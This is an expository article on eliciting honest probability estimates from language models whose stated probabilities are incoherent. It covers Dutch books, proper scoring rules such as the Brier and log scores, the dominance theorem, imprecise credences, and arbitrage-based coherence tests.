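# Eliciting honest probability estimates from language models with incoherent credences

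## Probability reports, coherence and scoring rules

People ask large language models for facts and also for probabilities, such as the probability that a drug will pass its trial or that a piece of code contains a bug. Statisticians' standard tool for eliciting honest probabilities from human forecasters is the scoring rule, which grades each forecast against what happened. A well-chosen rule gives the best expected grade to forecasters who report their actual beliefs. This assumes that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, which is often not true of a language model's.

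Suppose someone asks a model how likely the European Central Bank is to cut interest rates before July, and the model answers 0.7. In a fresh session, the same person asks how likely the bank is *not* to cut rates before July, and the model answers 0.5. Neither answer looks unreasonable by itself. But the bank will either cut or not cut, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.2. Anyone who wants the model's honest estimate of a cut therefore has two candidates, the 0.7 it gave directly and the 0.5 that its other answer implies.

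A stated probability is a number from 0 to 1 that a model gives in reply to a question. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured on the same scale. A model may state a probability without having a corresponding credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it at least plausible that language models have credences, but call the current evidence inconclusive.

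### What coherence demands

A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could produce all of them. A distribution spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible outcomes, and the probability of an event is the weight on the outcomes where it happens.

Coherent probabilities obey the familiar rules. The probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1. A conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts, so "a rate cut and a recession" can't have a higher probability than "a rate cut". The law of total probability is easier to break without noticing. Suppose a model gives a recession 0.4, a rate cut 0.9 if there is a recession, and a rate cut 0.5 if there isn't. Then it must give a rate cut 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, so an answer of 0.7 is incoherent. Checking answers two at a time isn't enough to detect every incoherence. If three candidates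 are running for one post and a model gives each of them a 0.4 chance of winning, any two of those probabilities are coherent together, but the three add up to 1.2.

The traditional argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities expose a forecaster to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to the bank cutting rates and 0.5 to the bank not cutting. At those probabilities, a bookmaker can charge the model 70 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if the bank cuts and 50 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it doesn't. The model spends €1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 20 cents whatever the bank does. A set of bets that guarantees a forecaster a loss at its own probabilities is called a Dutch book.

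The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that Dutch books and incoherence always go together. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, applies his theorem to language models: for any finite collection of events, the stated probabilities are safe from every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution could produce them. (The bookmaker may buy tickets as well as sell them, so numbers that add up to too little are just as exploitable.)

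The first half of the theorem is simple. If one distribution fits all the prices, every ticket is a fair bet under that distribution, so any bundle of tickets breaks even on average and can't lose in every case. For the other half, we can plot the two answers as the point (0.7, 0.5) on a graph. The possible outcomes are (1, 0) if the bank cuts and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs of answers are the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.7, 0.5) lies off that line. Whenever a point lies outside the coherent set, a straight boundary can separate the two, and the tilt of that boundary determines how many of each ticket the bookmaker should trade, which in this case means selling one of each.

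The test doesn't require waiting until July, because it uses only the model's own answers and the logical relations between the events. It is also complete, because a set of answers that passes can't fail any other coherence test on the same answers. Andrews then measures how incoherent the answers are by the largest profit the bookmaker can guarantee.

The test assumes that all the answers come from one forecaster. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing within that role, because it isn't clear that answers from different roles ought to agree. That seems right for a model playing an optimist in one session and a pessimist in the next. But the two answers about the central bank should still agree, because only the session and the wording changed.

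### Scoring rules

Write q for the probability a forecaster reports, and a for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scoring rules are then:

- Brier score: (q − a)²
- Log score: −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

Lower is better for both. A rule is proper when a forecaster with coherent probabilities expects its best score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the forecaster's probability for the event, so that it gives 1 − p to the opposite. Its expected score for reporting q is:

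p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain q, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is p.

The table shows this for a forecaster whose probability is 0.7. The last column uses the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a rule that looks just as reasonable.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected plain distance |
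|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and log scores, which are both proper, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7. If the penalty is the absolute distance between the report and the outcome, the forecaster does best by reporting 1, so that rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score penalizes reports of 0.5 and 0.9 equally in expectation, since both are 0.2 away from 0.7, while the log score penalizes 0.9 more and gives an infinite penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong.

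The p in the proof can be either the true probability of the outcome or the forecaster's own probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which builds the Brier score into a training reward, defines properness by the true probability. A case for honesty needs the forecaster's own probability, which leaves the algebra the same but changes what it guarantees. Someone who believes 0.7 about events that happen 40% of the time expects an average Brier score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, but will actually average 0.33. Reporting 0.7 is still the best policy given what that person believes. The difference is sharper for questions with a settled answer, such as who directed a film, because the objective probability is always 0 or 1. As Damani and colleagues point out, a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about such questions.

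On either reading, the proof weights the two outcomes by p and 1 − p. The model that answered 0.7 and 0.5 has not supplied weights of that form, so the proof does not yet determine its best report.

### Four readouts

The obvious way to get a probability from a human forecaster is to ask, but researchers have more options with a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can intervene at several points in this process, and a readout is whichever method they use to take a probability from the model. Keeling and Street describe three readouts, with examples about the film *Fight Club*, and a fourth that they treat as exploratory.

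The simplest way to elicit a probability from a model is to ask for one. For example, a researcher asks how confident the model is that David Fincher directed a particular film, and the model writes 75%. This measures what the model writes when asked about its confidence, and the answer may differ next time because the output is sampled at random.

Another method is to ignore what the model writes about its confidence and count its answers. If we ask who directed the film in a hundred separate sessions and 95 of the answers are Fincher, the estimate for Fincher is about 95%. If the answers split into 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Quentin Tarantino, it is about 40%. The count measures how much the answers vary, which depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's sampling is. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every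 time, so the estimate is close to 100% however unreliable the answer is.

In a third method, the researcher gives the model the claim, asks "True or False?", and reads the probability of the token "True" before a token is sampled. This takes only one run, but it measures how strongly the model favours one word at one place in one text, which can depend on the phrasing of the prompt as well as on what the model has learned about the claim's subject.

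Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a question. They train it on activations recorded for questions with known answers. The probe measures how much information about correctness the activations hold in a form the classifier can use. The probability it outputs depends on the classifier as much as on the model.

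These methods can give very different estimates for the same answers. Damani and colleagues tried three of them on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after training it with a reward for correct answers but none for sensible confidence. The test questions, from the HotpotQA dataset, require facts from two different paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly.

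| Readout | Ranking score | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between each band's confidence and its share of correct answers.

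The stated numbers look worthless here. A model that wrote 100% beside every answer would get exactly these three figures, since 37% of the answers were wrong. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones best, but they were far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer during its written reasoning, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes them. The probe's estimates were about right on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Writing 0.63 beside every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than the probe's.

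This is only one small model, and it was not trained to state its confidence well. Still, those rows don't look much like three noisy measurements of a single quantity.

### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and coherence

The Brier score in that table measures accuracy, which is how close the numbers came to the outcomes. Calibration is less demanding, and requires that, for example, 70% of the claims a forecaster gives 70% turn out true. An honest report matches what the reporter believes, whether or not the belief is a good one. Coherence depends only on whether the numbers are consistent with each other. A forecaster can have any one of these four properties and lack the other three. This is easiest to see with people, because nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

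Suppose a man believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and, never having compared the two beliefs, that the probability of a dry day is 0.3. If he reports both numbers, his reports are honest. But they are incoherent, because they sum to 1.2 instead of 1, and inaccurate, because it rains on only two such days out of ten.

A racing tipster privately believes that each of her picks has a 0.6 chance of winning. To impress her customers, she publishes a probability of 0.95 that the pick will win and, carelessly, 0.1 that it will lose. Every pick wins, so her Brier scores are very good, at 0.0025 for the win reports and 0.01 for the loss reports. But she misreported her beliefs, her two probabilities add up to 1.05, and her win reports were miscalibrated, because one in twenty of the picks should have lost.

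A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent, accurate or honest. Suppose a pundit assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of six claims about every football match: the home side wins, the away side wins, the match is a draw, and the denial of each. Exactly three of the six claims come true in every match, so he is perfectly calibrated. He is also incoherent, because his probabilities for the three mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1.5. His Brier score is 0.25, which anyone could get without knowing anything about football. If he privately thinks the home side is almost certain to win, he is also being dishonest.

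Coherent probability reports can still be dishonest and inaccurate. Suppose a forecaster in a desert announces a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.1 chance of no rain every day, while believing the chances are about even. His two reports sum to one, so no bookmaker can use a Dutch book to guarantee a profit from him, but he would probably lose money betting at those odds. Andrews similarly warns that a model satisfying every axiom of rational choice acts on some well-defined set of probabilities, but that those probabilities could be terrible.

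For language models, the gap between calibration and honesty is the hardest of these to pin down. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who pointed out in 2022 that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Suppose a model trained on thousands of weather bulletins writes "70%" because a good meteorologist would write that on such a day, and it rains on 70% of those days. The model's forecasts match the outcomes, but it is still predicting what a meteorologist would write. The match doesn't show whether the model has its own view about the rain, or whether that view is 0.7.

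For many purposes, it doesn't matter where a reported probability came from. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs rain to follow 70% forecasts 70% of the time, and Keeling and Street accept the same for engineers who only want a usable warning signal. The source matters when the question is whether a model is reporting what it believes. We can check accuracy and calibration against outcomes, and coherence by comparing the answers with each other, but checking honesty requires some independent evidence of what the model believes.

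### What developers ask of their models

The two best-known developers have published standards for their models that include honesty about uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists being "calibrated" as a component of honesty. Under this standard, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It should also acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

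That entry requires a model's beliefs to be calibrated and its reports to match those beliefs. If a model is 90% confident in a class of claims and only 60% of them are true, it can't meet both requirements by adjusting its reports, because reporting 90% would be miscalibrated and reporting 60% would misstate its confidence. It would have to lower its confidence first.

The same document also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty, so a model can't comply by hedging everything. But the honesty norms cover only sincere assertions. They don't apply to role-play or to persuasive essays written on request, and they hold the model's reasoning before its final answer to a weaker standard. This could matter for anyone collecting forecasts, because models are often told to answer as an expert forecaster would, and a number produced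 under that instruction is arguably role-play.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency together form one of the five values, and that they mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

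Both companies present these as aims. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and the web page that carries Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Anthropic's wording also assumes that the model "actually has" a level of confidence. A model that gives a rate cut a probability of 0.7 in one session and implies 0.5 in the next may be trying to follow Anthropic's instruction both times.

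## What a scoring rule rewards when the forecaster is incoherent

Suppose the two answers about the European Central Bank were credences, so that a forecaster has credence 0.7 that the bank will cut rates before July and credence 0.5 that it won't. We ask only for the probability of a cut, and we tell the forecaster beforehand that we will grade its answer with the Brier score. What should it report to get the best expected score?

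### Three candidates for the truthful report

If the forecaster reports a probability q of a cut, its expected Brier penalty is (1 − q)² times the probability of a cut plus q² times the probability of no cut. A coherent forecaster has only one way to choose those two probabilities, but this one has three.

It could weight a cut by its credence, 0.7, and "no cut" by the remainder, 0.3. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) explain the calculation this way in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Their example forecaster gives an event 0.6 and uses "the remaining probability" for the case where it doesn't happen. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best report is 0.7.

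It could just as well start from its credence in no cut. Then the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the best report is 0.5.

Or it could use both credences as they stand. Its expected penalty is then:

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.5q²

The slope of this expression is 2.4q − 1.4, which is zero when q = 1.4/2.4 = 0.7/1.2, so the best report is about 0.583.

The three methods still give different reports under any other proper rule, such as the log score. The first two still give 0.7 and 0.5. The third uses the weights 0.7 and 0.5, which are 1.2 times 0.583 and 0.417, two numbers that add up to 1. Multiplying every expected penalty by 1.2 doesn't change which report has the lowest, so the third method still gives 0.583.

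| Report | Expected penalty, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.308 |
| 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.292 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

Each report wins one column. (The columns aren't comparable with each other, because the last pair of weights adds up to 1.2.)

If the honest answer is the forecaster's credence in the event we asked about, which is a reasonable view, then the honest estimate depends on which of two equivalent questions we ask. We asked about a cut, so the honest answer is 0.7. If we had asked about no cut and subtracted the answer from 1, we would have recorded 0.5 as the probability of a cut, and the forecaster would have been just as honest. The third report, 0.583, uses both of the forecaster's credences but matches neither. Properness doesn't determine which of the three is the honest estimate.

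Even for coherent forecasters, the guarantee assumes that they are risk neutral and have no other stake in the outcome. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who believes a probability is 0.75 but reports 0.5 to make the payment certain. Tsakas (2021) points out in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that partisans may exaggerate their own candidate's chances even when a scoring rule pays them for accuracy.

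### The dominance theorem

Now suppose we ask both questions and add the two Brier scores, where lower is better. If the forecaster faithfully reports its credences of 0.7 for a cut and 0.5 for no cut, its total is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if the bank cuts and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it doesn't. If it reports 0.6 and 0.4 instead, its total is 0.32 or 0.72. Faithful reporting therefore makes its total 0.02 worse whether or not the bank cuts.

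The forecaster may not detect this. If it takes the questions one at a time, using the leftover method for each, it calculates an expected penalty of 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46 for the faithful pair and 0.22 + 0.26 = 0.48 for the other. It therefore expects switching to the other pair to increase its total penalty by 0.02, even though switching is certain to reduce it by 0.02.

One set of reports dominates another if it gets a better total score whatever happens. Predd and colleagues proved that something like this is always possible:

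- For every incoherent set of reports, some coherent set dominates it.
- For a coherent set of reports, no other set does even equally well in every case.

The theorem holds for any finite list of events, however they are related, and for any proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a report never makes the score jump. De Finetti had proved it for squared error. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that this condition can't be weakened further. This version also covers rules that score a whole set of probabilities at once instead of adding up separate scores.

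For the Brier score, the proof of the first part uses school geometry and the same graph as the Dutch book argument. The point f, here (0.7, 0.5), represents the forecaster's reports, and the point v represents what actually happens. The total Brier score is the squared distance from f to v.

The coherent points form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Every possible v belongs to this set. We call the coherent point nearest to f g, which here is (0.6, 0.4). In the triangle with corners f, g and v, the angle at g is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, we could move a little way from g towards v, stay inside the coherent set and get closer to f, which is impossible because g is the nearest point.

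With an angle of at least 90 degrees at g, Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|²

The left side is the score for reporting f, and the last term is the score for reporting g. So g scores better than f by at least |f − g|², whatever the outcome. In our example, this bound is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The angle is a right angle for both outcomes, so the improvement is exactly 0.02 in each.

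The second part follows from properness. A coherent set of reports comes from some probability distribution, and under that distribution it has a strictly better expected score than any other set. If another set scored at least as well in every case, its expected score would be at least as good, which is a contradiction.

For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a measure of separation called a Bregman divergence, and a similar inequality holds. Each rule has its own divergence, so the nearest coherent point depends on the rule, as *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) also explains. Under the log score, our forecaster's nearest coherent point has a probability of about 0.604 for a cut instead of 0.6.

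Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, which is called projection, can also serve as a practical repair. Checking a large set of related claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But partial projection also helps, because the triangle argument works for any closed convex set that contains all the possible outcomes, as Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. For example, we could require only that the probabilities of each claim and its denial add up to 1, and projection would still be guaranteed to improve the Brier score whenever it changed any of the probabilities.

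### Where score and honesty separate

Under the Brier score, the coherent reports certain to beat (0.7, 0.5) are those that give a cut a probability between about 0.588 and 0.608. None of the three candidates for the truthful report is in that range. Even 0.583, which takes account of both credences, would leave the forecaster slightly worse off if the bank cuts, with a penalty of 0.347 for (0.583, 0.417) against 0.34 for (0.7, 0.5).

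A forecaster that understands the theorem and cares only about its score would therefore report something like 0.6 and 0.4, although neither number is one of its credences. We couldn't tell from those reports that it was incoherent, because a forecaster that believed 0.6 and 0.4 would report the same numbers. A developer who uses the combined score as a training reward rewards these repaired answers over reports of the forecaster's actual credences.

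The guaranteed loss appears only if we grade both answers. A single probability is coherent by itself, so someone who asks only about a cut can't penalize the forecaster for what it would have said about no cut. The score penalizes incoherence only when the grader asks logically related questions and adds up the scores.

### What domination doesn't recommend

De Finetti imagined the score as a penalty paid in some currency, so his argument appealed to practical self-interest. The philosopher James Joyce used the same mathematics but treated the score as a measure of how far a person's credences are from the truth. If the credences are incoherent, some coherent set is certain to be closer to the truth, and on Joyce's view this makes the incoherent set irrational.

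Joyce denies that an incoherent person should adopt the credences that dominate their own. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* shows why with an example taken from Joyce and others. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, which is right, but his credence in tails is also 0.2.

| Credences in heads and tails | Brier score if heads | If tails | Average, given the known chance |
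|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, score better than Joshua's own however the coin lands, but he would be foolish to adopt them because he knows the coin isn't fair. He should keep his credence in heads and correct the one in tails. The corrected pair scores much worse than his current credences if the coin lands heads, so it doesn't dominate them, but it has by far the best average score. Joyce compared domination to an Arctic town being milder than an Antarctic research station in every season, which isn't a reason to move to the town.

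The central bank forecaster could be in the same position. Perhaps its 0.7 for a cut comes from a careful reading of the bank's statements, and its 0.5 for no cut is what it gives any question it hasn't thought about. Then the sensible correction is to keep the 0.7 and lower the 0.5 to 0.3. The theorem gives no reason to prefer that correction to any other, because its proof uses only the two numbers and the logical relation between them, not the evidence behind each number.

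An example from Predd and colleagues shows the same thing without relying on a known chance. It uses two events where the first can't happen without the second, such as a rate cut of at least half a point and a rate cut of any size. A forecaster who gives the larger cut 0.95 and any cut 0.55 is incoherent. The nearest coherent reports are 0.75 for both, but 0.6 for the larger cut and 0.9 for any cut also score better than the original reports whatever happens.

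| What the bank does | Score for 0.95 and 0.55 | For 0.75 and 0.75 | For 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts by half a point or more | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Makes a smaller cut | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
| Doesn't cut | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.17 |

Neither repair dominates the other. The first gives a small cut a probability of 0 and the second gives it 0.3, so a forecaster would need to know something about the bank to choose between them.

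Joyce's conclusion also doesn't establish a rule about reporting, because his argument is about what a rational person would believe. Even if it proved that the forecaster ought to have had credences of 0.6 and 0.4, "0.6" wouldn't honestly describe what the forecaster believes now.

### Does a little incoherence matter?

One could object that the penalty of 0.02 is small, that nobody is perfectly coherent, and that the forecaster's score will depend far more on whether it is right about the bank.

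This is largely correct for the guaranteed loss, which falls quickly as the excess over 1 shrinks. When the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1 + e, the nearest coherent pair is e/2 away on each, so the guaranteed loss under the Brier score is e²/2. An excess of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.02, and an excess of 0.02 gives a loss of only 0.0002.

Perfect coherence may be out of reach, so philosophers have asked whether it is better to be less incoherent. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, found that some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. The main one is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent point. If our forecaster goes halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, its penalty falls to 0.325 or 0.725, depending on the outcome. That is three quarters of the guaranteed reduction it would get by going all the way.

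But they also found that being less incoherent is not equivalent to being more accurate. The desert forecaster who announced a 0.9 chance of rain every day was perfectly coherent, so a coherence score can't replace an accuracy score, even as a rough guide to which of two forecasters is better.

Staffel argued in a later book that moving towards the nearest coherent point also has a practical benefit, because it reduces the guaranteed loss that a bookmaker can impose. Konek raises a problem for decisions, using an example in which Joshua chooses between two bets. The first pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The known chance of heads is 0.2, so the second bet is better, with an average payoff of 4.6 against 3.8.

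If Joshua uses his credence in heads to decide, he correctly picks the second bet. Suppose his credences in heads and tails then move gradually towards 0.5 each. Once his credence in heads passes 1/3, he switches to the worse bet, even though the sure loss a bookmaker can inflict on him has shrunk. At 0.34, that loss is 0.16 per unit staked, down from 0.30 at the start. Using his credence in tails instead wouldn't help, because it would have to pass 2/3 for him to choose the better bet, and on this path it ends at 0.5.

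Konek keeps Staffel's general strategy for defending approximate coherence but measures practical value by how well credences guide choices. He argues that if the measures of accuracy and practical value are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. Joshua's case still shows that a smaller Dutch book doesn't prove that repairing a model's answers has made them more useful.

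For someone who wants an honest estimate, the gap between the candidate answers is more relevant. It shrinks in proportion to the incoherence, not to its square. When the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.02, the direct answer differs by 0.02 from the one implied by the denial, which hardly matters for a question about interest rates.

A small incoherence matters more for rare events. Suppose a model gives a reactor accident a probability of 0.01 and no accident a probability of 0.97. The two answers add up to 0.98, and the certain loss under the Brier score is only 0.0002. But the direct estimate of the risk is 1%, while the estimate implied by the second answer is 3%. An insurer would care a great deal which estimate reflected the model's actual credence, so the claim that small incoherence does little harm is safe only when the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1.

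### Beliefs without a single number

The forecaster may not have exact credences, although we have assumed that it does. Its belief about a rate cut might be vague, with 0.7 and 0.5 as two attempts to put a number on it. Philosophers and statisticians often represent a vague belief by a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions.

A range of probabilities sometimes seems to describe a credence better than a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn of ten balls. You know that three are red, but you know nothing about the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is between 0.3 and 1. On one view, anyone who gives a single number claims to know more than they do, and the honest report is the whole range.

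Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule for reporting that range is strictly proper, meaning that no rule makes the forecaster's true credal set its uniquely best report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend the result slightly. They assume that the score is a single number, that it depends only on the belief and the truth, and that similar beliefs get similar scores. No score can meet these three conditions and also lead every rational forecaster, precise or not, to rate its own belief above all others.

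They would give up that last demand and require only that a forecaster judge its own belief to be among the best. Joyce would rather give up the assumption that accuracy is a single number. Neither choice restores the incentive that makes ordinary scoring rules useful. If several reports tie for best, the forecaster can pick any of them, and a score that isn't a single number may fail to rank the reports.

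Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar result for a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. For any credal set about the coin, some exact probability is at least as accurate whichever way the coin lands. This is because, as an exact probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises continuously from the lowest possible score to the highest, so some exact probability must match the credal set's accuracy on heads. That probability and the credal set must also be equally accurate on tails, since otherwise one would dominate the other, and Schoenfield assumes that no acceptable measure allows this when both are built from genuine probabilities. So a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to report the range rather than the exact number.

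Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove an even more discouraging version. They call a rule proper if reporting the forecaster's true credal set has at least as good an expected score as any other report, according to every distribution in that set. They show that any such rule gives all forecasts the same score.

For a yes-or-no question, compare a forecaster who believes exactly 0.6 with one who is completely ignorant, so that its credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. If honest reporting is always optimal, the first must expect "0.6" to score at least as well as "I have no idea". The second must expect "I have no idea" to score at least as well as "0.6" at every probability in its set, including 0.6, so the two reports tie there. The expected advantage of "I have no idea" is a straight-line function of the probability. Because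 it is never negative and equals zero at 0.6, inside its range, it must be zero everywhere. The two reports therefore get the same score whatever happens. The same argument applies to 0.1 or 0.9, so a forecaster gains nothing by choosing one number over another.

### Announcing how the forecast will be used

Singh and colleagues attribute the problem to indecision. A forecaster with a credal set can't always rank two reports, because one may have the higher expected payoff under some distributions in the set and the other under the rest. In their solution, the person who will act on the forecast, whom they call the decision-maker, announces an aggregation rule, which turns a set of expected payoffs into one number, such as their average or minimum. The forecaster ranks its reports by the same rule and receives a share of what the decision-maker earns.

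Announcing a single decision rule isn't enough to make the forecaster prefer reporting its true range. Suppose the forecaster's credal set for rain runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the decision-maker announces that she will act on the midpoint of whatever range she receives. She will act the same way whether the forecaster reports that range or exactly 0.5, so both reports earn the same score. In simulations of this case, Singh and colleagues confirmed that reporting exactly 0.5 tied for the best score. With a worst-case rule, other false ranges also tied with the true one.

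So the decision-maker announces a probability distribution over rules instead, and draws one only after receiving the report. For example, she might say she will act on a point between the two ends of the range, with every mixture of the ends equally likely. A false report of 0.5 now leads to a loss, because she will act on 0.5 whichever rule she draws, while the forecaster should want her to act on the bottom of its range when she draws the bottom, on the top when she draws the top, and so on. If her payoff falls with the square of her error, as in the Brier score, the average loss is about 0.003. Only reporting the true range avoids any loss, and the simulations gave the same result.

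This scheme requires that the draw give every mixture some chance and that the decision-maker's best action be different for every probability. Someone choosing how much insurance to buy may meet the second requirement, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't, because a wide range of probabilities leads to the same choice. The forecaster must also adopt the decision-maker's draw as its own way of settling its indecision. The proof doesn't apply to a forecaster that always assumes the worst. Even when these requirements are met, an incentive of 0.003 is very small. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

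More importantly for our forecaster, every member of a credal set is a coherent distribution. A vague belief is compatible with several distributions, whereas credences of exactly 0.7 and 0.5 are compatible with none. Dragonevskiy draws this distinction using the statistician Peter Walley's result that a forecaster's ranges for a set of claims avoid a guaranteed loss exactly when at least one coherent distribution fits inside all of them. Wide ranges express honest ignorance if some distribution fits them; otherwise the forecaster is incoherent, however wide the ranges are.

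Suppose the forecaster means "0.7, give or take 0.05" for a cut and "0.5, give or take 0.05" for no cut. The lowest values in those ranges are 0.65 and 0.45, which add up to 1.1, so the forecaster is still incoherent. If the margin is 0.1, the only coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. If it is wider than that, there is a range of distributions for a scheme like Singh and colleagues' to elicit.

Whether the forecaster's beliefs are that vague depends on the forecaster, however a researcher records its answers. Suppose it gives 0.7 and 0.5 for a cut, and the researcher writes down "between 0.5 and 0.7". If both credences are exact, that range describes the researcher's uncertainty about which one to use. It would look like a modest, imprecise forecast, but the forecaster never reported it.

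## Testing whether a model's probabilities fit together

If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a rate cut and 0.5 to no rate cut, it is easy to see that the two sum to more than 1. Conflicts among a dozen overlapping events are harder to spot, especially when they involve three or more answers at once. Andrews proposed measuring all of these conflicts in one calculation, as the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this measure to 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

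A researcher chooses events with known logical relations and asks the model for the probability of each one in a separate session. She then computes the arbitrage profit, which is the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. Separate sessions prevent the model from seeing its earlier answers and adjusting later ones to match. They also resemble ordinary use, where one person asks about a rate cut and another asks about a recession.

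### Computing the arbitrage profit

The calculation starts from the most specific outcomes that the events distinguish. Andrews and Sarkar asked about z, a share's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its last 60 daily returns. They divided the possible values of z into four bins, exactly one of which will occur: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Every event in the test is a combination of these bins, such as "z is between −1 and 1", and there are 14 combinations, excluding the impossible one and the certain one.

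Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ for the bookmaker's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. If outcome j happens, this bet earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i includes outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker can count on whatever the bets earn in the worst outcome, so the arbitrage profit is:

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

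Without the limit on the total stake, the bookmaker could double the profit by doubling every bet. The problem is a linear program because the stakes are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. Computers solve linear programs quickly, even with many events.

One unusually incoherent set of answers included these three:

- z from −1 to 0: 0.4000
- z from 0 to 1: 0.3833
- z from −1 to 1: 0.8167

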